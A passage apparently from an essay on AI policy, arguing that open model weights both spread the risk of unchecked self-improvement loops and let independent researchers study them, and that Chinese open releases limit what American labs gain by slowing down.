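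An outsider with those resources would still be far behind the leading developers, who have more chips and better models. The greater danger is that many people could run small loops at once, with nobody checking the resulting models for inherited faults. Open weights also let independent researchers look for those faults and repeat experiments like M2.7's loop under controlled conditions, which they can't do with a closed model.

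The open release of model weights also limits how much time American companies could gain by slowing down alone. Amodei writes that their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap holds and Chinese developers keep publishing the weights of their best models, then within about a year anyone could download a model with a research ability that Anthropic keeps behind a waiting period.
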